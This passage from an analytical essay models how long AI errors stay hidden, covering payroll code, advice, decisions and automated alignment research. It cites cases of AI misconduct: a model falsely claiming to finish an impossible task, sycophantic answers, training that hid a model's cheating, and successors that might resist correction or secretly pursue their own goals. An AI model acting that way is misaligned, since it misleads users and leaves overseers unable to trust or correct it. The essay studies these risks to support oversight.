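Whether this kind of training helps depends on how many faults it hides instead of removing. Suppose there are 100 faults, half easy to find and half hard, with the discovery rates used earlier (4 and 0.1 a year). Without training, 46 will still be hidden after a year. If training removes 45 of the easy faults and five of the hard ones, the total halves, but 41 will still be hidden after a year. If more than about six of those 45 easy faults were made hard to find instead of removed, more faults will be hidden after a year than without training.

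Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that repeated correction does not always hide a problem. Training a model against a detector can reward it for evading the detector, but using the detector only to check the finished model does not. However, he also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it.

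Other problems go unseen because nobody knows what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans, but never asks whether it could easily become a bomb, though the AI would have said yes. Herd's instruction to predict the consequences of major requests might have exposed the danger. It would probably have helped less with leaded petrol, another of Wentworth's examples, because the harm took decades to appear and no laboratory test could have shown it.

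Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees that gradual improvement would probably fail, but he doubts that anyone can know this in advance. He imagines developers starting with a fairly powerful, imperfectly corrigible AI and improving it under close watch. He gives a sudden jump in ability a 25% chance of ruining the attempt, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about what corrigibility means a 70% chance. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 30%. Harms describes the figures as thinking out loud.

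In the comments on his essay, a critic who appears to be Wentworth objects that training can reward a model for seeming to look for problems in its own reasoning, which may be easier than actually looking. The critic adds that some fields avoid this difficulty because enough customers can recognise a bad product. This fits the examples of invented court cases, which opposing lawyers recognised, and bad portfolios, which savers can't recognise.

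### Correcting a model and correcting its past work

Replacing a faulty model stops it from making new errors, but doesn't correct the code it wrote, the advice it gave or the decisions it made. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o within days of complaints that the model was flattering users, but that didn't help anyone who had already acted on a flattering answer.

Suppose an AI model writes 10,000 payroll programs on the same day, all of which assume that each person has only one contract. Each program has about a 10% chance a year of processing an employee with two contracts. A year later, the model's developer discovers the error and replaces the model overnight. By then, about 950 of the programs have miscalculated somebody's pension. Unless somebody also corrects the old programs, about 860 more will do so over the following year, even though the new model doesn't make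 this error.

To correct past work, the developer has to know which model produced it, where it is now and whom to tell. Drug makers print batch numbers on their packets for this purpose. Many AI coding tools leave no signature, so a recall of AI-written code would miss much of it. Advice is harder to recall, because the developer may have deleted the conversation or may not be allowed to read it, and the user may have passed the advice on. An organisation that has made wrong decisions has to decide each case again. Australia's government conceded in 2019 that Robodebt was unlawful, and it was still agreeing compensation in 2025.

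An old system's errors can also carry over to its replacement, as with the lender that trains a new model on its old records. Programmers who train a code generator on public code will include programs that earlier generators wrote, along with the assumptions in those programs.

### Telling an AI to look for old errors

An obedient AI could shorten the discovery delay if its principals told it to search its predecessors' work. Such searches can be fast. In one, Anthropic found its three incidents within about a day.

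The benefit of AI searches depends on whether they find errors that earlier checks missed. Suppose people find errors after two years on average, so that 78% are still hidden after six months. An AI search that finds 40% of these, about the share of known flaws that Forescout's scanner found, would leave 47% hidden. If two further searches each found 40% of the remaining errors, only 17% would still be hidden. But if the same tool misses the same errors every time, the figure stays at 47%. A model that searches for its own mistakes, or for those of a closely related model, is more likely to keep missing the same errors.

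Someone also has to judge the results. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. An AI could tell the lord that the powder will explode, but he knows too little chemistry to check, and a second AI might disagree. In such cases a search produces a list of possible errors that nobody can confirm. The method also needs truthful reports from the AIs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

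### Estimates for each kind of error

The table gives rough estimates of how often several kinds of AI error would surface too late. An error surfaces too late if nobody corrects it before the harm occurs. Apart from the four-year delay for security flaws, the delays and windows are assumptions, guided where possible by the cases already described.

| Kind of error | Average discovery delay | Correction window | Found too late | Quality of evidence |
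|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | 4 years | Until an attacker finds the flaw, 4 to 40 years on average | 10% to 53% | Good on delays in code written before AI tools; poor on attackers |
| Advice that somebody checks | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | 5% to 37% | Fair: several dated cases, all of them errors that somebody found |
| Advice that nobody checks | 10 years | 1 to 5 years | 61% to 90% | Very poor: no study has measured the delay |
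| Decisions: false accusations | Weeks, but repair can take years | 1 year | Almost none if appeals work, almost all if they don't | Fair: detailed histories of a few scandals |
| Decisions: wrong refusals | Unlimited unless somebody runs a test | Months | 90% to 100% | Good reasoning, but few measurements |
| Research used to build a successor | 2 years | 6 months | 78% | Very poor: no study has measured the delay |

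The lower figure for security flaws assumes that attackers find them at a tenth of the defenders' rate, and the higher figure assumes that both find them equally fast. Both figures allow three months for repairs. Ordinary bugs tend to be found sooner, and people can usually undo more of the harm. The estimate doesn't cover mistaken assumptions like the one in the payroll program, because nobody has measured how long they last.

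The range for checked advice is probably too low. People check court filings and published reports most closely, and the known cases don't include errors that the checkers missed. For unchecked advice, even a ten-year delay may be optimistic. A missed skin cancer eventually becomes apparent, but a saver may never learn that her portfolio was a poor choice. However, much bad advice does little harm, and the percentages apply only to errors that will do harm if nobody corrects them.

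Decisions need two rows because the delays have different causes. People falsely accused by a system usually know within weeks, so the share corrected too late is roughly the share whose complaints are not upheld within a year. In the four scandals described earlier, officials took between 20 months and 19 years to recognise the problem after the first clear warning. Those cases are famous because appeals failed, and there is no comparable list of systems whose errors staff corrected quickly. People wrongly refused a loan may have no way to show that they would have repaid. The lower figure of 90% comes from the earlier example, in which the lender approved a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise have refused and so found about a tenth of its mistakes.

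Using an AI that follows instructions would improve these figures less than one might expect, because in most rows the errors are in the AI's work, not its goals. The exception is research used to build a successor, where a mistake can affect whether the next model accepts correction.

### Research used to build the next model

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine a plan to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Agent 0 helps show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Training rewards agents for research that human judges approve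 of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly those the judges tend to miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't expect from a person, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

Agreement between studies may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose ten papers by AI agents all support the conclusion that the next model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong in a way that makes them all misleading, that chance is at least one in ten. The agreement may also delay discovery of the error, because people are less likely to recheck a conclusion that ten papers support.

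Scientists have often corrected such errors by continuing to work. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. They had no deadline, and believing in the aether for a few more decades did little harm. But developers who release a model based on a mistaken safety assessment may not be able to correct the mistake before it causes harm.

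Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for how long such errors would stay hidden. If the average is two years, close to the figure for all recorded bugs in the Linux kernel, and developers release a successor after six months, then e^(−0.5 × 0.5), or 78%, of the errors are still hidden at that release. The next table varies both assumptions.

| Average discovery delay | Successor after 2 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
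|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 year | 85% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 2 years | 92% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 4 years | 96% | 88% | 78% | 61% |

The two-month column is realistic for minor updates. Bowkis and colleagues' paper cites Anthropic's safety documents for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 4.7, from April. A new version may rely mostly on research much older than the previous release, which would have given people longer to find the errors. However, the 78% assumes that agents make every error at the start of the six months. If they make errors at a steady pace throughout, 88% are still hidden at the release.

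Carlsmith gives reasons to expect a lower figure. He separates empirical alignment research, which people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, such as working out an overall case for a model's safety, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about automating empirical research and wants to use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. If 70% of the errors are empirical, with an average delay of three months, and 30% are conceptual, with an average delay of five years, then 37% would still be hidden after six months, and about three-quarters of those would be conceptual.

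These percentages are the share of serious errors still hidden at release, not the chance that the successor is dangerous. If one research programme in ten contains an error serious enough to overturn its safety assessment, and 78% of such errors are still hidden at release, then about 8% of successors are released with a serious hidden error. Developers would also have to find the minor errors, because they can't always tell beforehand which errors are serious.

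The share of serious errors found too late also depends heavily on whether the successor still accepts correction. Suppose it does after 90% of these errors, which gives people three years from when each error is made to fix it. The other 10% make the successor resist, so people must fix those before its release. The share found too late then drops from 78% to 28%. This is the best argument for instruction-following AI in this setting, and it depends entirely on the longer window for correction. The argument fails if the serious errors are concentrated in the research meant to show that the successor accepts correction. Carlsmith notes that researchers can retry a failed capabilities experiment but may not get a second attempt after a flawed safety case.

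Hidden errors also pass from one model to the next. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing the measures that other agents use to judge their research, so a flaw in one measure would affect every later study that uses it. With a two-year average delay and a new model every six months, developers would release three or four models on average before anyone noticed the error.

Researchers could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Carlsmith suggests adding subtle mistakes to philosophical arguments and testing whether people who missed them at first can find them with AI help. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also using agents, tries to catch them. Like all error seeding, these tests would probably make discovery look easier than it is, but they would provide a first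 measured detection rate.

### More work, more hidden errors

The number of hidden errors can rise even if AI systems don't become less accurate and people don't become slower at finding mistakes. Suppose AI systems do 100,000 pieces of work in the first year and make one serious error in every 1,000. Each hidden error has the same chance of being found every month, and an error stays hidden for two years on average. The table compares a volume of work that doubles every year with one that stays the same.

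| Year | Errors made that year, if work doubles | Hidden at year's end, if work doubles | Hidden at year's end, if work is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 79 | 79 |
| 2 | 200 | 205 | 126 |
| 3 | 400 | 439 | 155 |
| 4 | 800 | 896 | 173 |

The number of hidden errors levels off at 200 if the volume of work is steady, but keeps doubling if the volume doubles every year. In the doubling case, 60% of all the errors made in the four years are still hidden at the end. Developers would have to halve the error rate every year to match the steady column while the work doubles. If they replaced the model with a perfect one at the end of the fourth year, 543 of the 896 errors hidden at that point would still be hidden a year later.

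The constant discovery rate is optimistic, because it assumes that checking effort doubles along with the work. Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to hurry as the volume grows, and so to miss more errors. In a June 2026 talk, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen similarly argues that oversight breaks down at scale. Suppose reviewers can find only 50 errors a year, however much work arrives. They find more in the first year than the 21 found in the model, but after four years 1,300 errors are hidden instead of 896.

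AI reviewers could keep up with the volume, since developers can run as many copies as they can pay for. But extra copies of one model would do little to catch errors that rest on an assumption all the copies share.
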